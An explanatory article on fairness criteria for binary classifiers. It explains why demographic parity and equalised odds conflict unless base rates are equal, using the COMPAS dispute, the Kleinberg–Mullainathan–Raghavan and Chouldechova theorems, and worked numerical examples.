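# Equal base rates as a reference for fairness: when demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold

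## Base rates, demographic parity and equalised odds

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when automated predictions about people are fair. Much of the work concerns binary classifiers, which are rules that use facts about a person to make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a defendant will reoffend. Lenders, employers and courts use such rules. A rule can work well for one group of people and badly for another, so researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests for whether it treats the groups alike.

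Demographic parity and equalised odds are two of the most common fairness criteria for classifiers. Demographic parity holds when the classifier selects the same share of each group. Equalised odds holds when it has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group. No useful classifier can satisfy both when the groups differ in their base rates, meaning how often the predicted outcome actually occurs. Some researchers have responded by evaluating classifiers on data they have adjusted so that the base rates match.

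### The rates, and an example

In a population with two groups, let G be a person's group, Y the real outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if it does not) and Ŷ the classifier's prediction (1 for positive, 0 for negative). People with Y = 1 are real positives, and those with Y = 0 are real negatives. The classifier "selects" a person when Ŷ = 1. In the formulas, P stands for a share, and the vertical bar means "among".

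- The base rate of group g is the share of its members who are real positives: P(Y = 1 | G = g). The difference between two groups' base rates is the base-rate gap.
- The selection rate is the share of the group that the classifier selects: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g).
- The true-positive rate is the share that it selects among the group's real positives: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g). One minus this number is the false-negative rate.
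- The false-positive rate is the share that it selects among the group's real negatives: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g).

Now suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 members each, with 600 real positives in A and 300 in B. The base-rate gap is 30 points. A classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, which gives these counts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
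| Real positives | 600 | 300 |
| Real negatives | 400 | 700 |
| Real positives selected | 480 | 240 |
| Real negatives selected | 80 | 140 |
| All selected | 560 | 380 |

A cell is all the people who share a group and a real outcome. For example, the 600 positives in A are one cell, and the 700 negatives in B are another. The classifier is informative, meaning that its true-positive rate differs from its false-positive rate. If the two rates were equal, it would do no better than selecting people at random.

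The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of real negatives. The denominator is easy to get wrong, and even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides by the number of people predicted to have the trait. In the example, the classifier wrongly selects 20% of the real negatives in each group, but these mistakes make up 14% of the people it selects in A and 37% in B.

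### Four tests

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The example misses demographic parity by 18 points, with selection rates of 56% and 38%. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) note that this is stricter than the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators apply to hiring. Under that rule, each race, sex or ethnic group should have a selection rate of at least 80% of the highest group's. The example also fails the four-fifths rule, since 38 is 68% of 56.

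Equalised odds, also called separation, requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this test under the name equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It allows selection rates to differ between groups only as far as differences in the outcome account for them. The example meets this condition exactly.

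Two more tests come up constantly in the same debates. Predictive parity requires that, among the people the classifier selects, the same share in each group are real positives:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Here the example fails badly, with 480 out of 560 in A (86%) and 240 out of 380 in B (63%). Calibration within groups is for classifiers that give a score S, such as an estimated probability, instead of a plain yes or no. In the version that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use, a fraction v of the people with score v must be real positives, in each group separately:

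P(Y = 1 | S = v, G = g) = v, for every score v and every group g

Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration does not guarantee predictive parity once a cutoff turns the score into a yes or no. Suppose that everyone above 0.5 counts as positive, and that these people mostly score 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B. Even if every score is accurate, the share of real positives among the selected will be higher in A.

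### What demographic parity and equalised odds protect, and what they miss

The case for demographic parity is strongest where selection distributes something valuable and every group has an equal claim to it. In such settings, Weerts's *Group Fairness Metrics* treats it as a measure of potential "allocation harm". Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Demographic parity also has the practical advantage that its formula doesn't include the true outcome, Y, so it can be calculated even when Y is unknown or people disagree about how to record it.

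Demographic parity also has a weakness because it ignores Y. Suppose a classifier selects 470 people from each group, choosing only real positives in A but choosing at random in B. Demographic parity holds, but the people selected from B will include about 141 real positives and 329 real negatives. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a similar case in which a company hires at the same rate from two groups, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The careless hires perform worse, so their group ends up with a poor track record because of how the company chose.

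Hardt and colleagues' second objection to demographic parity is that it rules out even a flawless classifier when base rates differ. They credit the argument to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. In the example, a flawless classifier would select 600 people in A and 300 in B. It would fail demographic parity by 30 points, compared with 18 for the error-prone classifier.

A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds because its true-positive rate is 1 and its false-positive rate is 0 in both groups. The criterion protects people who have the same outcome but belong to different groups. For example, an applicant in B who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one as an applicant in A who would repay. Barocas and colleagues see the underlying question as who bears the burden of misclassification. Hardt and colleagues argue that their test moves that burden from the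 disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can then reduce it by predicting better. However, when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so a rule that equalises them may serve some group worse than it could.

Equalised odds is only as good as the recorded values of Y, which in practice may be arrests, missed payments or managers' ratings. Suppose that 100 of the 700 recorded negatives in group B are really positives whom the record-keepers missed, and that the classifier selects 20% of them, as it does of the other recorded negatives. The recorded error rates still match those of A. But B has 400 real positives, of whom the classifier selects 240 + 20 = 260, so its actual true-positive rate in B is 65% instead of 80%. This difference does not appear in the equalised-odds calculation, which uses only the recorded values. Barocas and colleagues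 suggest that where people cannot agree on an adequate target to predict, the right course may be to stop using this kind of machine learning for the purpose.

Neither demographic parity nor equalised odds identifies the cause of a disparity. With two groups, two outcomes and two possible predictions, whether each test holds depends only on eight counts, one for each combination. Hardt and colleagues call tests of this kind "oblivious". A prejudiced decision maker could produce the same eight counts, and so the same gap in selection rates, as an inequality that arose long before anybody built the classifier.

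### The COMPAS dispute

Conflicts between fairness tests became a public issue in 2016, through an argument about COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe built to score criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Officials in many parts of the United States consulted it on bail, sentencing and parole. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with the real outcome, which it measured as a new arrest within two years. A "positive" prediction here means that the tool marked a defendant as a higher risk, which for ProPublica was any score of 5 or more.

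The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give the following rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (higher risk) | 59% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Real positives among the selected | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Morgan and Pass observe in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2019) that equalised odds is the general, formal version of ProPublica's complaint.

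Northpointe's reply rested on the last row of the table. Defendants of either race who were scored as higher-risk reoffended at nearly the same rate, so the tool came close to predictive parity. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, checked calibration and found that COMPAS satisfied it. ProPublica answered that the test might serve its customers, mainly judges, but looked very different to defendants, particularly those it wrongly classed as future criminals. The main disagreement seems to be that a judge who sees the score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to get that wrong.

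Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right, although *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data set inflated the reoffending rate, with little effect on the error rates. In 2016, the year of the dispute, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ, no risk score can satisfy both sides' demands except in special cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the controversy jumpstarted the literature on algorithmic fairness.

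As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971, in research on educational testing, that two leading definitions of a fair test could not both hold unless the test predicted perfectly or the outcome was uncorrelated with group membership. By 1976, researchers in that field had formulated the equivalents of predictive parity and equalised odds, but they then largely dropped the subject without settling on any definition.

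### The question for demographic parity and equalised odds

Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe asked for demographic parity, which COMPAS missed by 24 points. Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds in the A/B example. Raising B's selection rate to A's 56% would mean selecting another 180 people in B. Only 60 of the unselected people in B are real positives, so at least 120 of those added would be real negatives. B's false-positive rate would rise from 20% to at least 37%, while A's would not change.

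A better classifier might pass both tests. Or the problem may be the population, and the same classifier would pass both if the groups had equal base rates. A classifier's deployment population is the people an institution applies it to, with their actual base rates. A base-rate-equalised distribution, usually made from real data, gives every group the same base rate. On which of these two populations, if either, can an informative classifier pass both tests at once?

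## What Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved

In 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues proved a theorem about calibration within groups and a version of equal error rates, both for classifiers that give scores. They mention demographic parity only in a remark after the proof. But the theorem's conclusion depends on base rates, and the remark nearly settles whether demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold.

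### The model and its three conditions

In the model, each person has a feature vector, σ, that lists the available facts about them, such as income, debts and past loans. Among the people who share a feature vector, a fraction p_σ are real positives. The scoring procedure is given this fraction but has no information to distinguish those people from one another. If 40% of the applicants with a particular vector go on to repay, then 40% is the best estimate it can give of any one applicant's chance of repaying.

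The two groups differ in how common each feature vector is. In the model, p_σ is the same in both groups for people with the same vector σ, so also knowing a person's group adds no information. This assumption loses no generality, since the vector can include the group itself.

Kleinberg and colleagues define a risk assignment as any procedure that sorts people into bins and gives everyone in a bin the same score, a number from 0 to 1 that serves as their estimated probability of being a real positive. The procedure may split people with the same feature vector across several bins at random. Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about how the scores are produced, so their results apply to judges and doctors as much as to software. They also assume nothing about where the data come from, so the theorem applies to a base-rate-equalised distribution as well as to a deployment population.

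They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a bin's score equals its share of real positives.
- **Balance for the negative class:** the real negatives have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** the real positives have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration lets a decision maker treat people with equal scores alike, whatever their group. Suppose that among defendants with a score of 0.6, 70% of those in A reoffend but only 50% of those in B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to consider the defendant's group as well as the score. The balance conditions have the same purpose as equalised odds. If the defendants who never reoffend have an average score of 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B, those in A are rated as riskier even though neither group reoffends.

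Balance extends equal error rates from yes-or-no predictions to scores. If a classifier only gives scores of 0 and 1, the average score of the real negatives is the share of them who got a 1, which is the false-positive rate. The average score of the real positives is likewise the true-positive rate, so for such a classifier the two balance conditions together are the same as equalised odds. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) therefore calls the average score of the real negatives the "generalised" false-positive rate, and one minus the average score of the real positives the generalised false-negative rate.

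Groups with the same average score can still have different error rates. Suppose that every real negative in A scores 0.3, while in B half of them score 0 and half score 0.6. The average is 0.3 in both groups, so balance for the negative class holds. But if a decision maker selects everyone above 0.5, the false-positive rate is zero in A and 50% in B. Balance is therefore a weaker condition than equal error rates at every cutoff, which makes an impossibility theorem that assumes only balance stronger.

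### Theorem 1.1 and its proof

A risk assignment can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction (Theorem 1.1). Perfect prediction means that every p_σ is 0 or 1, so the feature vector determines each person's outcome.

In both of these cases, some risk assignment satisfies the conditions. With perfect prediction, it can give every real positive a 1 and every real negative a 0. With equal base rates, it can put everyone in one bin and use the base rate as the score. For example, if 40% of each group are real positives and everyone scores 0.4, the score is calibrated, and the average score is 0.4 for both positives and negatives in each group. Such a score doesn't distinguish between people, and whether a more useful one exists is a separate problem.

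The proof has two steps. The first uses calibration to find the sum of the scores in a group. If a bin with a score of 0.7 has 100 members from group A, then 70 of them are real positives, and their 100 scores also add up to 70. The same holds in every bin, so a group's scores add up to its number of real positives.

The second step uses balance. Let x be the average score of the real negatives and y the average score of the real positives. (This y is a score, unrelated to the outcome Y.) By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. In a group with N members and μ real positives, the scores add up to (N − μ)x + μy. Calibration makes this total equal to μ:

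(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Each group has its own version of this equation, which describes a straight line in x and y. In the A/B example, with 600 and 300 real positives out of 1,000, dividing by 1,000 gives:

- Group A: 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6, so y = 1 − (2/3)x
- Group B: 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3, so y = 1 − (7/3)x

Both lines pass through the point where x = 0 and y = 1, and they meet nowhere else because their slopes differ. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an average of 0 among the real negatives means that every one of them scores 0, and an average of 1 among the real positives means that every one of them scores 1. The prediction is therefore perfect. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would coincide, and the argument wouldn't rule out any point on them.

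The slopes differ because the groups have different ratios of real positives to real negatives. Calibration fixes the total score in each group, so any amount by which the positives fall short of 1 must be added to the scores of the negatives. In A, there are 600 positives and 400 negatives, so an average shortfall of 0.1 per positive adds 0.15 to the average negative's score. In B, there are 300 positives and 700 negatives, so the same shortfall adds only about 0.04. If the positives have the same average shortfall in both groups, the negatives in A must have a higher average score than those in B.

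Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the result with a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's risk of being a carrier must have at least one of three faults: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, it gives non-carriers of one sex higher scores on average, or it gives carriers of one sex higher scores on average. The paper does not recommend which fault to accept.

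### Keeping only one balance condition

A calibrated score can satisfy one of the two balance conditions. For instance, if the real negatives averaged 0.15 in both A and B, the real positives would average 0.9 in A and 0.65 in B. Kleinberg and colleagues left open the question of when such a compromise is possible, and Pleiss and colleagues answered it.

Their method makes predictions less accurate for the group whose predictions are better. Suppose the best available calibrated score gives real negatives an average of 0.15 in A but 0.10 in B. The method picks a quarter of B's members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, 0.3. The average for B's real negatives rises to 0.15, and the score stays calibrated.

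Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution does better if the starting scores are the best available. They still find the method unsatisfactory, since most practitioners would object to withholding information about people at random. They think it may be wiser in most cases to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened form of both.

### The approximate theorem

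Real scores rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, Theorem 1.2. It allows each condition to be off by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. (In both the 2016 text and the published version, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), the upper limit for calibration appears as 1 − ε, which is a misprint.) If a risk assignment meets all three conditions to within this tolerance, then the base-rate gap is at most f(ε), or the real positives average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

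f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

The approximate proof follows the exact proof with error tolerances added, then splits into two cases. If the base-rate gap is √ε or less, the base rates are already approximately equal and there is nothing more to show. If the gap is larger, the equations limit how far the real positives can fall short of a perfect score. This limit comes from dividing an error of roughly ε by a gap of at least √ε, so the shortfall is at most roughly √ε.

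The square root makes the theorem loose. For ε = 0.01, f(ε) is 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.105, so when a score meets every condition to within 1%, the theorem places no limit on its errors unless the base-rate gap is more than 10.5 points. For ε = 0.05, f(ε) is about 0.32, which exceeds the 30-point gap between A and B, so the theorem gives no information about that example. For the 12-point gap in the COMPAS data, it gives no information once ε exceeds about 0.012.

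Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive a bound that is often tighter. They subtract one group's equation from the other's, which for A and B gives

0.3 × (x + 1 − y) = 0

Here x is the average error on the real negatives and 1 − y is the average error on the real positives. Neither can be below zero, so both must be zero. When the conditions hold only roughly, the right-hand side is small instead of zero, and dividing it by the base-rate gap gives a limit on the errors. Suppose a score is exactly calibrated and x and y each differ by at most 0.05 between A and B. Then the average distance between a person's score and their real outcome is at most 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, in each group. Giving everyone their group's base rate as a score would produce an average distance of 0.48 in A and 0.42 in B, so the limit is a real constraint here, where Theorem 1.2 provides none.

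Matsui Smola and Smola also point out that the argument uses calibration only through each group's average score. The theorem applies even if a score is miscalibrated in every bin, as long as each group's average score matches its base rate.

### Chouldechova's result for yes-or-no predictions

At about the same time, Chouldechova proved a parallel result for yes-or-no predictions. It has predictive parity in place of calibration, and ordinary error rates in place of average scores. When base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies predictive parity can't have both equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates. The result follows from an identity that holds in any group with base rate p:

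FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of real positives among the people selected.

The identity is a way of counting false positives. The true positives are the real positives times (1 − FNR). For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the number of real negatives then gives the false-positive rate, and the ratio of real positives to real negatives is p/(1 − p). The A/B example gives these values:

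| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 600/400 = 1.50 | 300/700 = 0.43 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 80/480 = 0.17 | 140/240 = 0.58 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Product, equal to FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The false-positive rates match only because the predictive values differ. If a new classifier raised B's predictive value to A's 86% and kept the false-negative rate at 20%, the second row would be 0.17 in both groups, and B's false-positive rate would fall to 5.7%, compared with 20% in A.

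For COMPAS, the base rates of 51% and 39% make p/(1 − p) about 1.6 times as large for black defendants as for white defendants. If predictive values and false-negative rates had been equal, the false-positive rate would also have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, mainly because the false-negative rates differed too. So the base rates explain why predictive parity had to come with some imbalance, but they don't determine its size or which error rate it affects. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff for "higher risk" was too low, but Chouldechova found that large imbalances remained at the stricter cutoff they preferred.

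Her result has wider exceptions than Theorem 1.1. For example, a classifier could select half of the real positives in each group and no real negatives. It would miss many people, but it would satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds whatever the base rates, because everyone it selected would be a real positive. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the only exceptions are classifiers with no false positives or no true positives.

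Theorem 1.1 does not have this exception, because calibration also covers the people the classifier does not select. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a yes-or-no classifier as a risk assignment with two bins, each scored by its share of real positives. In the imagined case, 43% of the unselected people in A would be real positives, compared with 18% in B, so no single score for that bin could be calibrated in both groups.

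*The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) extends the conflict to a third measure, the number of people selected divided by the number of real positives. When base rates differ and a classifier makes both false positives and false negatives, equalising any one of predictive values, error rates or this ratio across groups rules out full equality in the other two. COMPAS marked 2,174 black defendants as higher risk, and 1,901 black defendants reoffended, a ratio of 1.14. For white defendants the figures were 854 and 966, a ratio of 0.88.

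### Calibrated scores can still lead to equal error rates

A calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates, as Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) show in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. They require the score to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions made by applying a cutoff to it. Both requirements can be met whenever there is a classifier with equal error rates for which, in each group, the share of real positives is at least as high as the cutoff among the people selected and below the cutoff among everyone else.

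The A/B classifier passes at a cutoff of 0.5. To build the score, give each person the share of real positives among the members of their own group who got the same prediction:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of those selected | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Score of those not selected | 0.27 | 0.10 |

These scores are calibrated within each group. Everyone the classifier selected scores above 0.5 and everyone else scores below it, so a cutoff of 0.5 gives the same decisions and the error rates remain equal. Balance fails, as Theorem 1.1 implies it must, because the real negatives average 0.39 in A and 0.20 in B. The construction would also fail at a cutoff of 0.7, because the selected people in B score only 0.63.

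Reich and Vijaykumar applied a refined version of this method to COMPAS and eliminated the differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Calibration alone therefore did not make the disparities ProPublica found unavoidable. However, removing them means giving up predictive parity and, in general, some accuracy.

### The remark on demographic parity

Kleinberg and colleagues define statistical parity, their name for demographic parity, as two groups having the same average score, counting all their members. They stress that this differs from balance, which compares only people with the same outcome. They also consider statistical parity often infeasible or undesirable in risk assessment. In their disease example, a calibrated test has to give women higher scores on average, because more women are carriers.

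Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan remark after their proof that when base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies statistical parity, calibration and both balance conditions.

When base rates differ, statistical parity conflicts with calibration. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the averages in A and B must be 0.6 and 0.3.

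When base rates differ, statistical parity also conflicts with the two balance conditions taken together. A group's overall average score is (1 − p)x + py, where p is its base rate, x is the average score of its real negatives and y is the average score of its real positives. If x is 0.2 and y is 0.8 in both groups, the overall average is 0.56 in A and 0.38 in B, because A has a larger share of real positives. These averages equal the selection rates of the A/B classifier.

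Kleinberg and colleagues state this last conflict without exceptions, but it disappears when x and y are equal, because a group's average score then doesn't depend on how many real positives it has. For example, giving everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies statistical parity and both balance conditions at any base rates, though it isn't calibrated in A or B.

A score can fall under this exception and still be informative. Suppose all the real negatives score 0.5, while half of the real positives score 0 and the other half score 1. Every cell averages 0.5, yet each person's outcome can be read from their score. This can't happen with yes-or-no predictions, because x is then the false-positive rate and y is the true-positive rate, and a classifier is uninformative if those two are equal.

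## Why demographic parity and equalised odds conflict unless base rates are equal

Everyone whom a yes-or-no classifier selects is either a real positive or a real negative. A group's selection rate is therefore a weighted average of its true-positive and false-positive rates, with weights that depend on the base rate:

selection rate = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

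In the A/B example, both groups have the same error rates, so the selection rates of 56% and 38% differ only because of these weights.

### The selection-gap identity

The selection gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. Write p for a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR for its true-positive and false-positive rates. Then

selection gap = p_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

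This follows from comparing both groups with a hypothetical group that has A's base rate and B's error rates. The hypothetical group's selection rate would be p_A × TPR_B + (1 − p_A) × FPR_B. A's selection rate differs from this only because of the error rates, which gives the first two terms. B's differs from it only because of the base rate, which gives the third. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the same identity for whole distributions of scores. Swapping the groups gives an equally valid version, with p_B in the weights and A's error rates in the last term.

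In the A/B example, the first two terms are zero and the third is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18, which accounts for the full 18-point gap.

COMPAS had a selection gap of 24 points between black and white defendants. The difference in true-positive rates accounts for about 10 points, the difference in false-positive rates for another 10, and the difference in base rates for only 3.5. If black defendants had had the same error rates as white defendants, the difference in base rates would still have left a selection gap of 3.5 points.

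### The incompatibility theorem

Equalised odds makes the first two terms zero and leaves a single TPR and a single FPR for both groups:

selection gap = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalised odds, the difference between two groups' selection rates equals the difference between their base rates multiplied by TPR minus FPR. Demographic parity requires this product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. An informative classifier, whose TPR and FPR differ, can therefore satisfy both criteria only if the groups' base rates are equal. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that impossibility results about demographic parity have been less prominent in public debate than the dispute over COMPAS.

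A classifier whose TPR equals its FPR selects actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate, as a lottery would. Defrance and De Bie (2023) list demographic parity, equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates as a "possible" combination at unequal base rates. This is consistent with the theorem, because their equations for this combination force TPR to equal FPR. By their definition, a combination is possible if the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions can vary over some range. A lottery meets this definition because it can select any share of people.

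*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that the conflict disappears if equalised odds is relaxed to equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates but not equal false-positive rates. In the example, the classifier could select 56% of B and keep B's true-positive rate at 80%, but B's false-positive rate would have to rise to 46%, compared with 20% in A. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) similarly finds that predictive parity and equal opportunity can both hold at unequal base rates if the false-positive rates are allowed to differ.

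The theorem also depends on there being only two outcomes. Suppose that borrowers can default, repay late or repay on time, and that a lender's classifier selects 20% of defaulters, 50% of late payers and 80% of punctual payers in both groups. If these borrowers make up 20%, 60% and 20% of one group and 40%, 20% and 40% of the other, the classifier selects half of each group. It satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds and is informative, although the groups' outcomes differ. The second group has higher shares of both defaulters and punctual payers, and their effects on the selection rate cancel out.

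For scores, the result depends on whether the tests compare only averages or the whole distribution. The earlier score, which gives every real negative 0.5, half of the real positives 0 and the other half 1, satisfies both tests when they compare averages. But if a decision maker selects everyone above 0.6, half of the real positives and none of the real negatives pass. That selects 30% of A and 15% of B, which violates demographic parity. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, a score can satisfy both tests at every cutoff only if it has the same distribution among real positives as among real negatives, and so contains no information about the outcome.

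### The conflict on a graph

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, present the result graphically. They put the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis, so each group is a point. Equalised odds means that the two groups are at the same point. If a group has base rate p and selection rate q, its point must lie on the line

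TPR = q/p − ((1 − p)/p) × FPR

Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate, q. For each group, the combinations of true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) that give this selection rate form a line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so both must be at a point where the lines cross. When base rates differ, the lines cross only where TPR and FPR both equal q, and there the classifier does no better than selecting people at random.

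Their example is an imaginary bank that uses a classifier to choose which mortgage applications to investigate. There are 6,000 applicants from the experienced workforce, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 from the young workforce, of whom 10% would. Bargh and colleagues compare four ways of selecting them (each cell gives the experienced group first, then the young group):

| What is equal | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Selection rate |
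|---|---|---|---|
| All three rates | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Both error rates | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| True-positive and selection rates | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| False-positive and selection rates | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

The first row satisfies both tests, but the bank selects applicants at random and turns away 70% of those who would repay. The third row satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity. The bank selects 1,800 experienced applicants, of whom 1,400 would repay, and 600 young applicants, of whom 140 would. The share of selected applicants who would repay is therefore 78% in the experienced group and 23% in the young group.

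If a bank uses one score for everybody, moving the cutoff traces a curve on the graph, called the ROC curve, from the bottom left corner to the top right. A useful score's curve lies above the diagonal. Suppose that both groups have the same curve and that using the same cutoff for both satisfies equalised odds. To select 30% of each group, the bank must set each group's cutoff where that group's line meets the curve. The lines meet the curve at different points, because they cross each other only on the diagonal. The bank therefore needs a lower cutoff for young applicants, which gives them both a higher true-positive rate and a higher false-positive rate.

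### Different exceptions from the 2016 theorem

The 2016 theorem on calibration and balance makes an exception for perfect prediction. Perfect prediction does not reconcile equalised odds with demographic parity when base rates differ, because a perfect classifier's selection gap equals the full base-rate gap. No classifier that satisfies equalised odds is further from demographic parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) presents the same fact more encouragingly, as a guarantee that equalised odds never produces a selection gap larger than the base-rate gap.

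| | Calibration and both balance conditions | Demographic parity and equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | Possible | Possible |
| Unequal base rates, perfect prediction | Possible | Impossible |
| Unequal base rates, uninformative prediction | Impossible | Possible |
| Unequal base rates, anything in between | Impossible | Impossible |

The two theorems have different exceptions because their lines cross at different points on the graph. The proof of the 2016 theorem used two lines, with slopes of −2/3 for A and −7/3 for B, and the lines for demographic parity have the same slopes. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its own base rate, so the lines cross in the corner for perfect prediction. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same selection rate, so the lines cross on the diagonal for lotteries. If the base rates are equal, the two lines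 coincide in either case, and this is the only exception the theorems share.

Demographic parity and equal predictive values can both hold only if base rates are equal. Predictive values are equal when the share of real positives is the same across groups among the people selected, and also among those not selected. A group's base rate is the average of these two shares, weighted by how many people are selected and how many are not. If the shares and the selection rates are the same across groups, the base rates must be too. *Machine learning fairness notions* wrongly lists uninformative classifiers as another exception. If a lottery selected people from groups A and B, with base rates of 60% and 30%, the shares of real positives among those selected would also be 60% and 30%, so the predictive values would differ.

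### What follows when base rates are equal

When base rates are equal, the last term of the identity disappears, so equalised odds implies demographic parity. In fact it implies much more:

P(Ŷ, Y | G) = P(Ŷ | Y, G) × P(Y | G) = P(Ŷ | Y) × P(Y) = P(Ŷ, Y)

We can drop G from the first factor because of equalised odds, and from the second because base rates are equal. The prediction and the outcome are then jointly independent of the group, so each combination of the two is equally common in every group. This step works for any number of groups or outcomes.

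Suppose both groups had a base rate of 45% and the classifier kept its true positive rate of 0.8 and false positive rate of 0.2. Each group would then have 36% true positives, 11% false positives, 9% false negatives and 44% true negatives. Any measure that depends only on these four shares is the same in both groups. The selection rate is 36% + 11% = 47%, so demographic parity holds. Of the people selected, 36/47, or 77%, are true positives, so predictive parity holds too. Defrance and De Bie observe that equal base rates make any combination of their seven fairness measures achievable, because both groups can then have the same four shares. They set this case aside because base rates are a property of the data, which a classifier's designer does not control.

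If the two groups have identical tables, they also have the same average benefit, provided that each combination of prediction and outcome is worth the same to members of both groups. *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) proves that neither group is at a disadvantage in average benefit when base rates are equal and equalised odds holds. The proof assumes that false positives and false negatives are equally valuable to the people concerned, but this assumption is unnecessary because identical tables give identical averages whatever the values are.

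Fadina and Schmidt also note that demographic parity and equalised odds together do not guarantee equal benefits. In their college admissions example, being admitted and succeeding is worth $170,000, and in the simplest version every other outcome is worth nothing. If a college admitted half of each group by lottery, it would satisfy both criteria. But the average benefit would be $51,000 per applicant in A and $25,500 in B, because twice as many of those admitted from A would succeed.

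### How much unfairness an informative classifier needs

Small violations of the two tests leave some room for an informative classifier, and the identity shows how much. Measure informativeness in a group as the size of the difference between TPR and FPR. Moving the other terms of the identity to one side gives the base-rate gap times informativeness. The weights p and 1 − p add up to 1, so the weighted sum of the error-rate gaps can't be larger than the larger of the two. In each group, therefore,

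informativeness ≤ (selection gap + larger error-rate gap) / base-rate gap

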